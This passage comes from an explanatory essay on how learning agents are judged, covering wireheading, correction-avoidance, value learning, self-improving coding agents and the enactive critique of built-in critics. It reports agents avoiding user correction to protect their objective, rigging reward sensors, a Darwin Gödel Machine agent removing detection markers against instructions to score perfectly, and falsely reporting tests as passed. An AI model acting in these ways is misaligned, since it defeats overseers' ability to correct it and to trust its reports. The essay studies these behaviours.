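|---|---|
| By whatever reward function it will have later | Sets both weights to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present function, foreseeing how a new one would change its behaviour | Leaves the weights alone but avoids the user |
| By its present function, planning as if it would always follow that function | Neither avoids the user nor changes the weights |
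| By the function the user intends, which it tries to learn | Goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds |

Foresight prevents the agent from damaging its own standard, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid correction. Everitt and colleagues say the better design depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its standard from accidents or that the user can change it. But an agent without foresight prepares only for its current objective, so it might push the only diamond into a corner and be unable to retrieve it after the user corrects the objective.

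Existing learning methods may already differ in how they treat future changes to the standard. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will choose the best available action afterwards, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually chooses. Earlier analyses cited by Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to the standard, whereas some variants of SARSA may take them into account. A designer who chooses a learning algorithm could therefore decide how an agent treats correction without realising it.

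A standard can also become unusable when the agent's picture of the world changes. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner that works on two squares and earns one point for each clean square at each time step. Suppose it gets a better camera and replaces its map of the two squares with a detailed map of the dust on the floor. The new map has no squares, and nothing on it is simply clean or dirty. Even if the robot keeps its original formula, the formula no longer determines what it should clean. Someone first has to decide how much dust makes an area dirty and whether a thin film everywhere is worse than a single pile. Different decisions could produce the same scores in every situation the old map could represent, but different scores in the rest.

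*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) calls this problem ontology identification and lists it among those its own proposal leaves open. The paper also points out that an agent that evaluates its own utility function usually has to apply it to its internal representation of the world. If that representation is a neural network that the designers cannot interpret, they may be unable to write a suitable function. A person who looks at the floor and presses a button does not have this problem, because their judgement does not depend on the robot's map. Changes in the agent's picture of the world are therefore a reason to leave the standard with a person outside the agent, but they also count against requiring the standard to be a fixed formula.

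### Learning the standard from a person

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent could try to maximise a utility function that it has to learn from what it observes. This approach, called value learning, leaves the standard with a person and gives the agent only an estimate of it. Everitt and Hutter developed a version in which the agent learns from rewards. In their chess example, a judge looks at the board and issues a reward equal to the board's true utility. The agent sees only what its sensor reports, and it may be able to alter the sensor.

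An agent that is uncertain about the standard still has an incentive to wirehead. Suppose the agent is considering two possible utility functions. Both give a neutral position 0, but one gives a lost game −1 and the other gives it +1. The agent correctly thinks the function that penalises losing is more likely, and gives it a probability of 2/3. Now suppose it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the function that rewards losing is compatible with that report, so the agent would conclude that the judge wanted it to lose. It therefore expects a value of 1 from this plan, compared with 0 from staying in a neutral position. Everitt and Hutter show that without further restrictions, a value learner of this kind ranks its actions exactly as an ordinary reward-maximising agent does.

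They solve the problem by restricting which actions the agent may take. The agent can predict the reward it will observe in two ways, from its model of the world, including its sensors, and from its beliefs about the utility function. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every situation that could result. If it loses and rigs its sensor, its model of the world predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the utility function give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the action is forbidden. With a working sensor the predictions agree, and losing has an expected value of

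2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

which is worse than staying in a neutral position.

The agent can still learn under this restriction. It cannot take actions that it expects to push its beliefs in a particular direction, but the reward it observes can still change those beliefs. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

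Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea in a small simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. The ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state in which a faulty sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent took only permitted actions, and under most settings these led only to states with a working sensor. This method spares the designer from having to list everything that counts as tampering. But the proof covers only an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward. It also assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor works, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee that in general. The restriction also cannot stop other people from tampering with the sensor.

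A value learner has to aim at the standard it is trying to discover, not at its best current estimate of that standard. An agent that pursued its current estimate, updating it as it learned, would judge its future estimates by its present one. It would therefore have a reason to avoid learning, or even to remove its own ability to learn.

The designer must therefore give the agent an account of how what people do and say relates to what they want. If the account is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues (2021) raise this difficulty and add that an agent eager to learn a person's preferences might use unacceptable means, such as forceful interrogation.

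### When refining one's values is worth it

Value learning assumes that somebody already has the right utility function, but people are often unsure of their own values. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) ask when an agent that is unsure of its values should refine them before acting. The agent may be a person, an institution or a machine. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. Any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other. On reflection, they find that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that suits both.

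In London and Mohseni's model, the agent starts with its best available option, A, which it values at U(A). It then considers whether to distinguish two more specific versions of A, whose values u₁ and u₂ it does not yet know. Let q be the probability that doing A would mean doing the first version. Their main theorem rests on three assumptions.

- The agent's present valuation of A equals the average valuation it expects to have after reflection: U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂], where E stands for the expected value. They call this the refinement reflection principle.
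- The agent thinks there is some chance that the two versions differ in value.
- Reflection costs nothing.

Under these conditions, if both versions are possible, reflection strictly raises the expected value of the agent's best option. The proof relies on the fact that the larger of two unequal numbers is greater than any weighted average of them. Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 5. She thinks one way of dividing it is worth 8 and the other 2, but she does not yet know which is which, and without reflection she is equally likely to end up with either. If she reflects first, she can choose the one worth 8, a gain of 3.

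Reflection usually takes time or other resources. London and Mohseni also show that if each further round is expected to bring a smaller gain than the last, with the gains shrinking towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the value of the resources it uses. If successive rounds would bring the arborist gains of 3, 1.5 and 0.75, and each uses resources worth 1, she should stop after two, with a net gain of 2.5.

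The theorem does not justify replacing one's values with others that are easier to satisfy. When the robot considers switching its weights from cans to bottles, it knows that its valuation of 10 cans and 2 bottles will fall from 10 to 2. The reflection principle rules out such predictable changes. Everitt and Hutter's restriction on value learners similarly forbids actions that the agent expects to shift its beliefs about the standard. London and Mohseni say they are modelling how an agent specifies its existing commitments more precisely, not how its preferences are transformed. Their advice to "refine, then maximize" is therefore compatible with judging changes by one's present standard.

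The theorem may not be specifically about values. The arborist may have wanted the seeds all along and discovered only that she could have them without the rind. The inequality in the proof holds whether she has clarified her values or just noticed a new option. London and Mohseni argue that refining one's values is more than a way of acquiring information, because extra information can leave a player worse off in a competitive game, whereas refinement can turn a zero-sum game into one in which both sides can gain. But for this to happen, the players must think their interests might not be exactly opposed, and London and Mohseni concede that this condition fails for games such as chess and poker. In their bargaining model, the gains are largest when the two sides want entirely different things, in which case refinement doubles what each side gets. The arborist and the baker come close to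 this case.

Refinement may also help when an agent's own values conflict. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may find a more specific way of telling the truth that is both more honest and kinder than keeping quiet, and can then choose it without weighing one value against the other. London and Mohseni prove that reflection has a positive probability of producing such an option if the agent's uncertainty allows for one, but they do not claim that it always will.

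The reflection principle is probably the hardest assumption for an artificial agent to satisfy. If reflection tended to make a program favour whatever was easiest to achieve, a designer who noticed this could predict the direction of the change. The theorem would then no longer show that reflection is worthwhile, however carefully the program reflected.

### Self-improving systems with fixed tests

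Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody had a feasible way to implement the idea until capable agents based on large language models appeared. Even then, it is usually impossible to prove in advance that a change to such an agent will help. For example, an additional tool may improve one model's performance and worsen another's.

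*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent examines the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code. The system is more likely to pick high-scoring agents with few descendants, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

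The agents may change their tools and working methods. For example, one learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. They cannot change the language model itself, the tests, or the rules for archiving and picking agents. This is close to what Russell and Norvig recommend, because the system can change how its agents work but not what counts as good work.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks it was tested on from SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, compared with 20.0 per cent for the initial agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These scores reflect the language models of the time, but the improvement carried over to conditions outside the original test, which makes it hard to explain as mere exploitation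 of that test. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, although it had never been selected for its Polyglot results. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with a newer one, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the initial agent using the same new model.

Not every step had to be an improvement by the standard. In the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the score fell twice before rising again. A version of the system without an archive, which always built on its latest agent, did worse. But the approach relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at improving itself, and the tests measure self-improvement only indirectly.

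Other self-improving systems set some of these limits differently. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it runs. Gödel Agent, which came before the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the more recent Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* attributes gains in several domains to this approach. Someone still has to measure those gains, and being able to edit its own method of improvement does not entitle an agent to evaluate its own results.

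Zhang and colleagues also report a case in which the score rose without real improvement. They ran the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote out made-up tool use as if it were real. Once it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, they had the program attach special markers to genuine uses of tools. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using it. The researchers scored agents from 0 to 2 and hid the checking code from them.

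One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and the fault remained. The checker was outside the agent and unaltered, but it depended on evidence that the agent's own code produced. Keeping the standard fixed did not prevent the agent from tampering with the information the standard received.

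The change may not have been an attempt to cheat. A comment in the new code describes it as a switch to a more structured format for recording tool use. Selection by score would reward such a change whatever the reason for it, so the episode is not evidence that the agent had acquired goals of its own. Hiding the checking code did seem to help, since Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour more often when agents could read that code. Concealment may become harder with more capable systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation had tried to find out how they were being scored.

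Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part that can evaluate and halt the rest, and that the system cannot modify. To catch the agent that removed the markers, this part would also have to collect its own evidence, for example by directly recording which tools the agent used.

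## The view that judgement belongs to the whole agent and not to a separate part

An inner critic and an outside examiner are both separate from whatever carries out the task they judge. Supporters of the enactive approach to the mind reject this separation for living things. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out the approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). The approach treats perceiving and thinking as things a living body does in its surroundings, rather than as processing between sensing and acting.

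Supporters of this view hold that organisms have ends of their own, and in that sense they accept that organisms have a value system. But they object to the idea that the value system is a separate internal critic, which Edelman proposed for brains and Pfeifer and Scheier proposed for robots.

### Value without a value module

Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, define the value of a situation by its effect on a process that sustains itself, could break down, and makes something a distinct individual. Their main example is metabolism. A cell makes the molecules and membrane that let it keep making them, and if enough of these processes stop, the cell falls apart. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it helps the bacterium sustain itself, and this would be true even if nothing inside the bacterium represented sugar as good. The can-collecting robot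 does not depend on its work in this way, because its body will still be there even if it never finds another can.

Di Paolo and colleagues hold that an organism makes sense of its situation only if it monitors its own state, detects that it is drifting towards the limits of survival, and acts to reverse the drift. A cell that merely survives a change in its surroundings has not judged that change. Although this monitoring and correction resembles the work of a critic, enactive theorists attribute it to the whole organism rather than to one component that instructs the others.

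Di Paolo and colleagues consider an animal whose genes contain the value "food is good". A mutation could change this to "poison is good", and poison would then be good for the mutant even while killing it, which they find strange. On their account, poison could become good for an animal only if its body changed so that it thrived on the substance, which would then be food. They give the example of a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug until he tolerates an amount that would kill most people and cannot live without it. The drug now has the opposite value for him because his whole body has changed.

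These cases are more convincing about what is good for an organism than about how the organism detects it. Di Paolo and colleagues themselves mention a bacterium that swims towards saccharine as if it were sugar. The mutant that seeks out poison could be making a similar mistake, with worse consequences. Its survival would be the performance standard, and its sense of taste would be part of a critic that applied the standard badly.

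The enactive account also does not reduce every value to survival. A smoker's addiction may have a metabolic explanation, but smoking does not keep the smoker alive as breathing does. A body may also fight to survive an overdose that the person took in order to die. Di Paolo and colleagues therefore reject the idea that all of an organism's values derive from metabolism. They say that how the different kinds of value fit together in one self is an unsolved problem.

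They compare locating value in a particular brain structure to saying that a car's speed is in the gas pedal. Speed belongs to the whole moving car, but a speedometer can still measure it. Many speedometers calculate speed from the rotation of the wheels, so they are accurate only if the wheels are the expected size. A value system in the brain might likewise measure something that belongs to the whole animal, as long as the rest of the animal worked as expected.

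### The ghost in the machine

Julie Rutkowska, who studied infant development at the University of Sussex, had raised a related objection a decade earlier. In *Computation, Dynamics and Sensory-Motor Development* (1996), she asked whether built-in value schemes are a vestigial "ghost in the machine", the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's mocking phrase for Descartes's picture of a mind that operates the body from within. A value scheme is much simpler than such a mind, but it too directs the body by a purpose that the body had no part in forming.

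Her main example was Darwin III, a simulated nervous system with an eye and a jointed arm, which Edelman and his colleagues gave a value scheme for reaching. At first the arm flails at random, but after enough practice it reaches for objects reliably. If the researchers disconnect the value scheme, the system never learns to reach.

Rutkowska took this to show that the designers had built the outcome into the system and credited evolution for it, without explaining how such a scheme could have evolved. A defender of internal critics could instead cite it as evidence that learning requires them. Rutkowska also doubted that the arm had acquired anything new. She thought Darwin III's progress resembled that of young chicks wearing prisms, which peck to one side of the grain. With practice their pecks cluster more tightly, but still in the wrong place, so the chicks seem to be refining a coordination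 they already had.

She also objected that value schemes limit what a system can learn. In an experiment by Scheier and Pfeifer, a robot learned which objects it could grasp, which it could push and which it should ignore. It needed one value scheme for grasping and another for pushing. The robot could physically slap or shake things, as infants do, and might have done so by chance, but nothing would have reinforced those actions. Infants surely do not have a separate value scheme for every action they come to perform.

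This objection applies to value schemes that specify a behaviour, and is much weaker against more general ones. For example, the penalty for thirst in Singh and colleagues' experiments specified no movements, so an agent could learn whatever route led to water. Rutkowska herself accepted that development may require some form of value that works like reinforcement.

### A robot that estimated its own success

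Rohde and Di Paolo built a simulation to find out how a signal that tracks success might arise. Their robot was round, with two wheels and two light sensors. One sensor faced left and the other right, and their fields of view overlapped by 60 degrees straight ahead. Each sensor registered only whether light reached it, not how bright the light was. A small neural network drove the wheels and produced another output, between 0 and 1, meant to estimate how well the robot was doing. At this stage the estimate affected nothing else in the robot.

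The researchers did not design the network by hand. They started with 30 candidates, scored them, kept the best third and varied those to produce the next generation. In each trial the robot faced a series of four to six lights, which appeared one at a time at random distances. The score for a trial was

F = F_D × F_E + 0.001 × F_D.

F_D measured light-seeking, mainly by how much of the distance to the light the robot closed and how long it stayed close. F_E measured how well the estimate followed the robot's progress, and was above zero only if the estimate beat a constant guess. Because the formula multiplies the two, a robot had to do both well to score highly. A robot with an F_D of 0.6 and a useless estimate would score 0.0006, while an F_E of 0.5 would raise its score to 0.3006. The formula's small final term gave evolution something to improve before any robot could estimate its progress.

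Rohde and Di Paolo then analysed one evolved robot in detail, choosing it because it was simple and used the most common strategy. It had no neurons between its inputs and outputs and hardly any memory. Its behaviour and its estimate depended on which sensors the light reached:

| Sensors receiving light | Movement | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Slowly forward, veering slightly right | About 0 |
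| Right only | Sharper turn to the right | About 0 |
| Both | Almost straight ahead | About 0.5 |
| Left only | Turn to the left | About 0.8 |

The estimate was therefore highest when light reached only the left sensor. This makes no sense as a measure of distance, since a light on the left may be near or far away. Yet the estimate followed the robot's progress remarkably well.

The average estimate rose because of the way the robot moved. The robot turned right until its left sensor detected the light, then kept the light within that sensor's range. As it approached, the light repeatedly passed in and out of the right sensor's range, and the straight stretches, when both sensors were active, became shorter. At the light, the robot circled anticlockwise, always keeping the light on its left. If both sensors are active for 90 per cent of the time early in the approach and 50 per cent later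 on, the average estimate rises from 0.53 to 0.65, and reaches 0.8 when the robot is circling the light.

In one trial the robot's estimate disagreed with the researchers' measure. A new light happened to appear on the robot's left, so the estimate was high although the robot had made no progress towards the light. Rohde and Di Paolo preferred the estimate, which they called "justified optimism", because the robot was about to reach the light. Here the estimate resembled a value function more than a reward. The researchers had already refined F_E repeatedly, but automated selection still sometimes replaced solutions they thought good with less sophisticated ones. They evidently had a standard that the formula did not fully capture.

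### When the estimate guided learning

In the next experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo used the robot's own estimate as the critic, in place of the score F. They fixed the part of the network that produced the estimate and let evolution alter only the three connections from the sensors to the motors. They used evolution across generations to stand in for learning within a lifetime, in keeping with Edelman's comparison of the two.

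The robot quickly became worse at seeking light, although the connections had changed only slightly. After 50 generations it avoided the light, moving around it in a large circle.

The estimate had been accurate only because the original robot rarely had the light on its left sensor alone for long unless it had arrived. Once selection rewarded a high estimate in itself, any movement that kept the light on the left was good enough. A robot that drives anticlockwise around a distant light can keep its estimate near 0.8 without getting any closer, whereas one that approaches the light spends part of the time at 0.5. Each change in movement also changed what a high estimate indicated, and the altered estimate then guided further changes. Rohde and Di Paolo call this process semantic drift. Similarly, a mechanic who adjusted a car only to raise its speedometer reading might fit much smaller wheels,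 which would raise the reading without making the car faster.

The robot's case is close to that of Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, which dumps dirt to pick it up again. In both, a measure that was informative about one way of behaving became misleading when the machine changed its behaviour to score well on it. The robot was not wireheading, because the estimator itself stayed the same.

A further set of experiments let the estimate influence the rest of the network while the robot was moving. Evolution most often added a connection from the estimating neuron back to itself, which improved the estimate but not the light-seeking. In some networks, however, the robot could not seek light properly without this neuron. The neuron passed on a roughly inverted copy of the right sensor's signal, which helped the robot turn left at the right moments.

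A neuroscientist who examined such a robot would find a neuron whose activity tracked success and without which the robot performed badly, but would be wrong to conclude that the neuron evaluated the robot's behaviour and guided it accordingly. The comparison with real brains is incomplete, however, because the brain cells that Edelman's supporters cite modulate lasting changes in connections, while the robot's task required no such changes, as Rohde and Di Paolo acknowledge.

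They also noticed that robots evolved for both tasks were worse at finding lights than robots evolved only to find them. To find out why, they took successful light-seekers and evolved them to estimate as well, fixing the way some moved and letting the movement of others keep evolving. The robots with fixed movement did better on average at both tasks, although Rohde and Di Paolo had expected the opposite, since evolving movement could adapt to make estimation easier. When movement kept evolving, good solutions repeatedly broke down, apparently because small changes in behaviour upset the estimate, which is a problem for a critic whose purpose is to change behaviour.

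### How much the robot shows about critics

The best reply for a defender of internal critics is that the researchers selected this estimator on the wrong basis. They chose it for how well it matched the progress of a robot that moved in a particular way, before any robot had to learn from it. In Ackley and Littman's simulation, by contrast, an evaluator that taught its owner to circle food at a distance would probably have died out. The robot's sensors made the problem worse. A critic based on a brightness sensor would depend less on how the robot moved, because such a sensor responds more strongly near a lamp.

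So the experiment shows that a signal can be accurate throughout an agent's existing behaviour and still be a bad guide for changing it. It does not show that a separate critic cannot work, but anyone who wants to use such a signal as a critic needs to test it on the behaviour that learning from it might produce. Di Paolo and colleagues later called the decline in light-seeking "hardly surprising", given how the estimator worked. They also accept that value systems can work in robots with a limited range of behaviour, where rigid wiring keeps the signal's meaning constant.

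The best enactive reply is based on living bodies being less rigid. They grow, suffer injuries and constantly replace their material, and a fixed critic cannot detect that its signals no longer mean what they did. Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues found that people who had lost their sight could learn to perceive visually when a head-mounted camera relayed its images as patterns of touch on the skin. Di Paolo and colleagues ask what built-in mechanism could have assigned visual meaning to those touches. A defender of the fixed critic might answer that only the interpretation of the touches had to be new, and that the person could still judge whether it was working by familiar standards, such as whether they bumped into things.

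As an alternative to a separate critic, Di Paolo and colleagues also describe a light-seeking robot that Di Paolo simulated in 2000. Whenever a neuron's activity left a target range, the neuron changed its connections to bring the activity back. Artificial evolution had selected neural networks for the robot both for finding lights and for keeping their neurons within range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which had never happened during evolution. The robot at first moved away from the light but over time began to approach lights again, although no part of it measured whether it was approaching them.

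This is better evidence for the enactive view than the failure of the earlier estimator, because here an agent corrects its behaviour without a dedicated critic. But the agent still contains a criterion, since every neuron has a target range and responds when its activity leaves that range. This criterion applies only to the neurons' activity, not to light. The robot recovers its light-seeking because evolution has linked stable activity to finding lights, and that link may not survive every change. If another way of moving also kept the neurons within range, nothing in the network would favour approaching the light.

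The experimenters kept a performance standard throughout. By that standard, the robot that circled the light had become worse at seeking light, while its own estimate of its performance had improved. Every learning system may therefore still need a standard somewhere. An enactive theorist would answer that nobody has to write one for organisms, because their own survival provides it. The simulated robots cannot support that answer, because they did not have to eat or repair themselves, and on the enactive definition it is therefore doubtful that anything was good or bad for them. Rohde and Di Paolo describe their model as deliberately minimal and say that it illustrates a conceptual argument rather than the workings of a real brain.

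### What an engineer would have to build

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turn the view into two design principles. An artificial agent should produce and maintain itself as an individual under conditions where it could fail to do so, and it should regulate its interactions with its surroundings to avoid that failure. An ordinary robot that recharges when its battery is low satisfies neither principle fully, because if the battery runs flat, the robot stays intact and can be recharged. An enactive robot would have to keep its own body from falling apart, as a cell does.

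Machines whose bodies maintain themselves have proved difficult to build, as Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) admit in *The Problem of Meaning*. They favour a substitute, first proposed by Di Paolo, in which the robot's patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves, rather like habits, but its body need not. They suggest that active inference, a mathematical framework that describes agents as acting to stay in the states they expect, could help researchers model these patterns. Such a robot would have norms of its own, because some actions would help sustain its habits and others would disrupt them. But a habit can sustain itself without doing any good, as smoking does, so these norms need not be ones the designer or anyone else would endorse.

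Froese and Ziemke mainly want to build models that explain natural minds, and they say the shortcomings of existing robots might not matter for engineering. An engineer who wants cans collected may even prefer a robot with no ends of its own. With an enactive robot, the engineer would have to arrange for collecting cans to help the robot maintain itself. If the robot then found an easier way to maintain itself, it would have no reason of its own to keep collecting cans.

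## Whether anything can learn without evaluating

Di Paolo's light-seeking robot learned to approach lights again after he swapped its sensors, although no part of it measured its progress. If learning is generally possible without such measurements, the argument that every learner needs its own critic fails. The best candidates for learning without evaluation are methods that researchers call "value-free" or that omit rewards or objectives. Each lacks something that people call a value system, but most still have a performance standard, and several also have a critic.

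### Learning from reward without a value function

Many reinforcement learning programs estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, then choose the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods do not need a stored estimate. They directly adjust the policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. In REINFORCE, an early method of this kind by Ronald Williams, the agent acts for a while and then changes the policy's parameters, θ, by

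Δθ = α × Σₜ Gₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave the action the agent took at step t. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ ln π makes that action more probable. Gₜ is the total reward the agent received from that step onwards, and α controls the size of the change. The rule therefore reinforces an action more strongly when more reward follows it.

Suppose the can-collecting robot again has a low battery and two periods left, so that waiting twice earns 1 and recharging before searching earns 2. The robot starts by choosing each plan half the time, and its only parameter is its preference for recharging. If α is 0.1 and ∇ ln π is 0.5 for recharging and −0.5 for waiting, each try at recharging raises the preference by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and each try at waiting lowers it by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The robot gradually comes to prefer recharging without storing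 an estimate of what either plan is worth.

*Value-free reinforcement learning* (Bennett, Niv and Langdon, 2021) proposed this kind of policy optimisation as a minimal model of operant behaviour, which is behaviour an animal learns from its consequences. Supporters argue that such models explain most of the same findings as models with learned values, and make fewer assumptions. Some animal data favour them. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, a REINFORCE-type model fitted the behaviour of nine mice significantly better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters.

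But "value-free" here means only that the model has no lasting value function. Rewards still drive the learning, and if every reward were zero, the policy would never change. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that these methods do represent value, though only during learning. Gₜ estimates an action's value from a single attempt. The agent uses this estimate to update the policy and then discards it, so they describe the critic as "volatile".

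They support this by pointing out that the immediate reward cannot in general replace Gₜ. A robot that learned only from the first period's reward would come to prefer waiting. The substitution works in tasks where choices don't affect later ones, such as choosing between slot machines. Psychologists often use such tasks, and Fox and Loewenstein think this may have made policy-gradient methods look more value-free than they are.

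Whether Gₜ counts as a representation of value is partly a matter of terminology, since it is a sum of rewards the agent has already received. Some variants do not compute even that sum. They keep a fading record of recent choices, and each reward strengthens the choices still on record. Fox and Loewenstein acknowledge these variants but reply that value can still be calculated from the stored record. Either way, the method has no persistent value function, but it does have a performance standard, which is the reward. It also has a critic in Russell and Norvig's undemanding sense, because the learning element receives feedback on how well the agent did, though nothing in the formula gives the agent ends of its own.

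### Habits that form by repetition

Habits are a harder case for the view that learning requires evaluation. More than a century ago, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, under which animals tend to repeat actions that lead to rewards. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* points out that he also proposed a less famous law of exercise, under which people tend to repeat what they have done before, whether or not it was rewarded.

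Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig turned the second idea into a computational model in *Habits without values* (2019). Each action has a habit strength, H, in each situation. After each choice, the strength of every available action changes by

ΔH = α(a − H),

where a is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others. With α at 0.1, a new habit has a strength of 0.1 after one repetition, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten. The formula contains no reward, and the action's consequences make no difference to it.

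The model reproduces several findings about animal habits. A rat that has pressed a lever for food many times may keep pressing when it is no longer hungry, or when food arrives just as often without pressing. Psychologists call these effects insensitivity to outcome devaluation and to contingency degradation. The model also explains why people and animals in experiments tend to repeat their last choice regardless of feedback, and why some reward schedules produce habits faster than others.

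The full model also contains a second, goal-directed system that does learn values, and the two systems together determine what the agent does. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a simulation in which action A brings a reward half the time and action B never does. After 1,000 trials the probabilities swap. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is now better, but the habit system continues to favour A until the agent has chosen B consistently for some time. The habit system copies the choices of the system that evaluates, even after those choices stop being good.

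A system that learns only by repetition does not learn anything useful unless it can copy one that learns from reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) studied mice that heard a burst of tones and had to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. In a simulation of the task, a system that learned only by repetition kept choosing sides at random. A system that learned from reward mastered the task alone, but learning was faster when the two were combined. Repetition began to help once the simulated animal was fairly consistently choosing a particular side for each sound.

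The mice's brains seemed to work in a similar way. Greenstreet and colleagues measured the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning, at the tail of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The release accompanied movement and shrank as the mice learned which movement went with which sound. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, which made the same movement harder to predict. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect on it. When the researchers stimulated extra release as a mouse made its choice, the mouse became more likely over the session to repeat that choice after similar sounds. The mice did not seek out places where they received the stimulation, which suggests it did not act as a reward.

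Temporarily silencing cells in this region had no significant effect on choices early in training. The effect began to grow consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time. This fits the researchers' proposal that a value-based system learns the task first and a value-free one gradually takes over. An expert mouse may therefore act without evaluating its options at the time, but its habits preserve the results of earlier evaluations. Greenstreet and colleagues say that the associations behind these habits can be seen as storing long-term value, although no reward signal reinforced them directly.

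Some evidence suggests that people can also form habits without rewards. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, trained volunteers on two new tasks over several days. One task offered rewards but varied how often people chose an option independently of its value. In the other, people followed instructions about what to choose and received no rewards. Choosing an option more often during training led to stronger habits in later tests. These habits had little relation to those that older, value-based methods measure, and the researchers found no link to the habits people reported in everyday life.

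An unrewarded task may still involve evaluation. People following instructions can usually use them to tell whether they have pressed the right key. The absence of evaluation is harder to establish than the absence of reward, so a similar caution applies to *The Law of Recency*, which concludes from other experiments that habitual behaviour does not require reinforcement.

The habit rule itself has no value system in any of the three senses. It uses no criterion of better behaviour, contains nothing that assesses behaviour, and gives the agent nothing to seek or protect. If learning is any lasting change caused by experience, the rule shows that learning does not require a critic. If learning means improvement, a habit qualifies only when some measure outside the rule shows a gain, such as faster responses or less need for attention.

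Yet the rule can also be described as correcting an error. The term a − H is the difference between what the agent did and how strongly its habit predicted it, and the rule reduces the square of that difference. On this description, a habit learner has a standard, which is to predict its own actions, but it could meet that standard perfectly by repeating a useless action forever.

### Whether accurate prediction is a standard

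A language model learns by predicting what comes next in a text, usually a word or part of a word. If it assigns probability p to the word that actually comes next, its loss on that word is usually −ln p. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 3.00 when p is 0.05. Training changes the model to lower the average loss over a huge collection of text. Nobody has to mark any sentence as good or bad, so the model may seem to learn without evaluation.

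The loss is a performance standard, since it determines which of two sets of predictions is better, but it is only one of several possible standards. Suppose two models predict the same two words. The first gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, while the second gives each 0.4 and puts 0.6 on a wrong word each time. The first model does better on correct first guesses, with one against none. But the second has the lower average loss, 0.92 against 2.36, because the logarithm heavily penalises the first model for giving a correct word a probability of only 0.01. So even when a system is told to make predictions that agree with the evidence, someone still has to decide which disagreements matter most.

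Training also involves a fairly complete critic. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, traces the loss back through the network and calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the loss. This covers the three tasks that Dietterich and Buchanan gave the critic: evaluation, credit assignment and recommending changes. But the critic is part of the training procedure, and the finished model can produce text without it.

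The standard is also narrow. When a text contains a false statement, a model that predicts that statement gets a lower loss than one that predicts the truth. A low loss therefore does not show that a model's answers are true or useful. It also does not show that the model seeks accurate predictions for their own sake, because training can select for a result that the trained system does not pursue.

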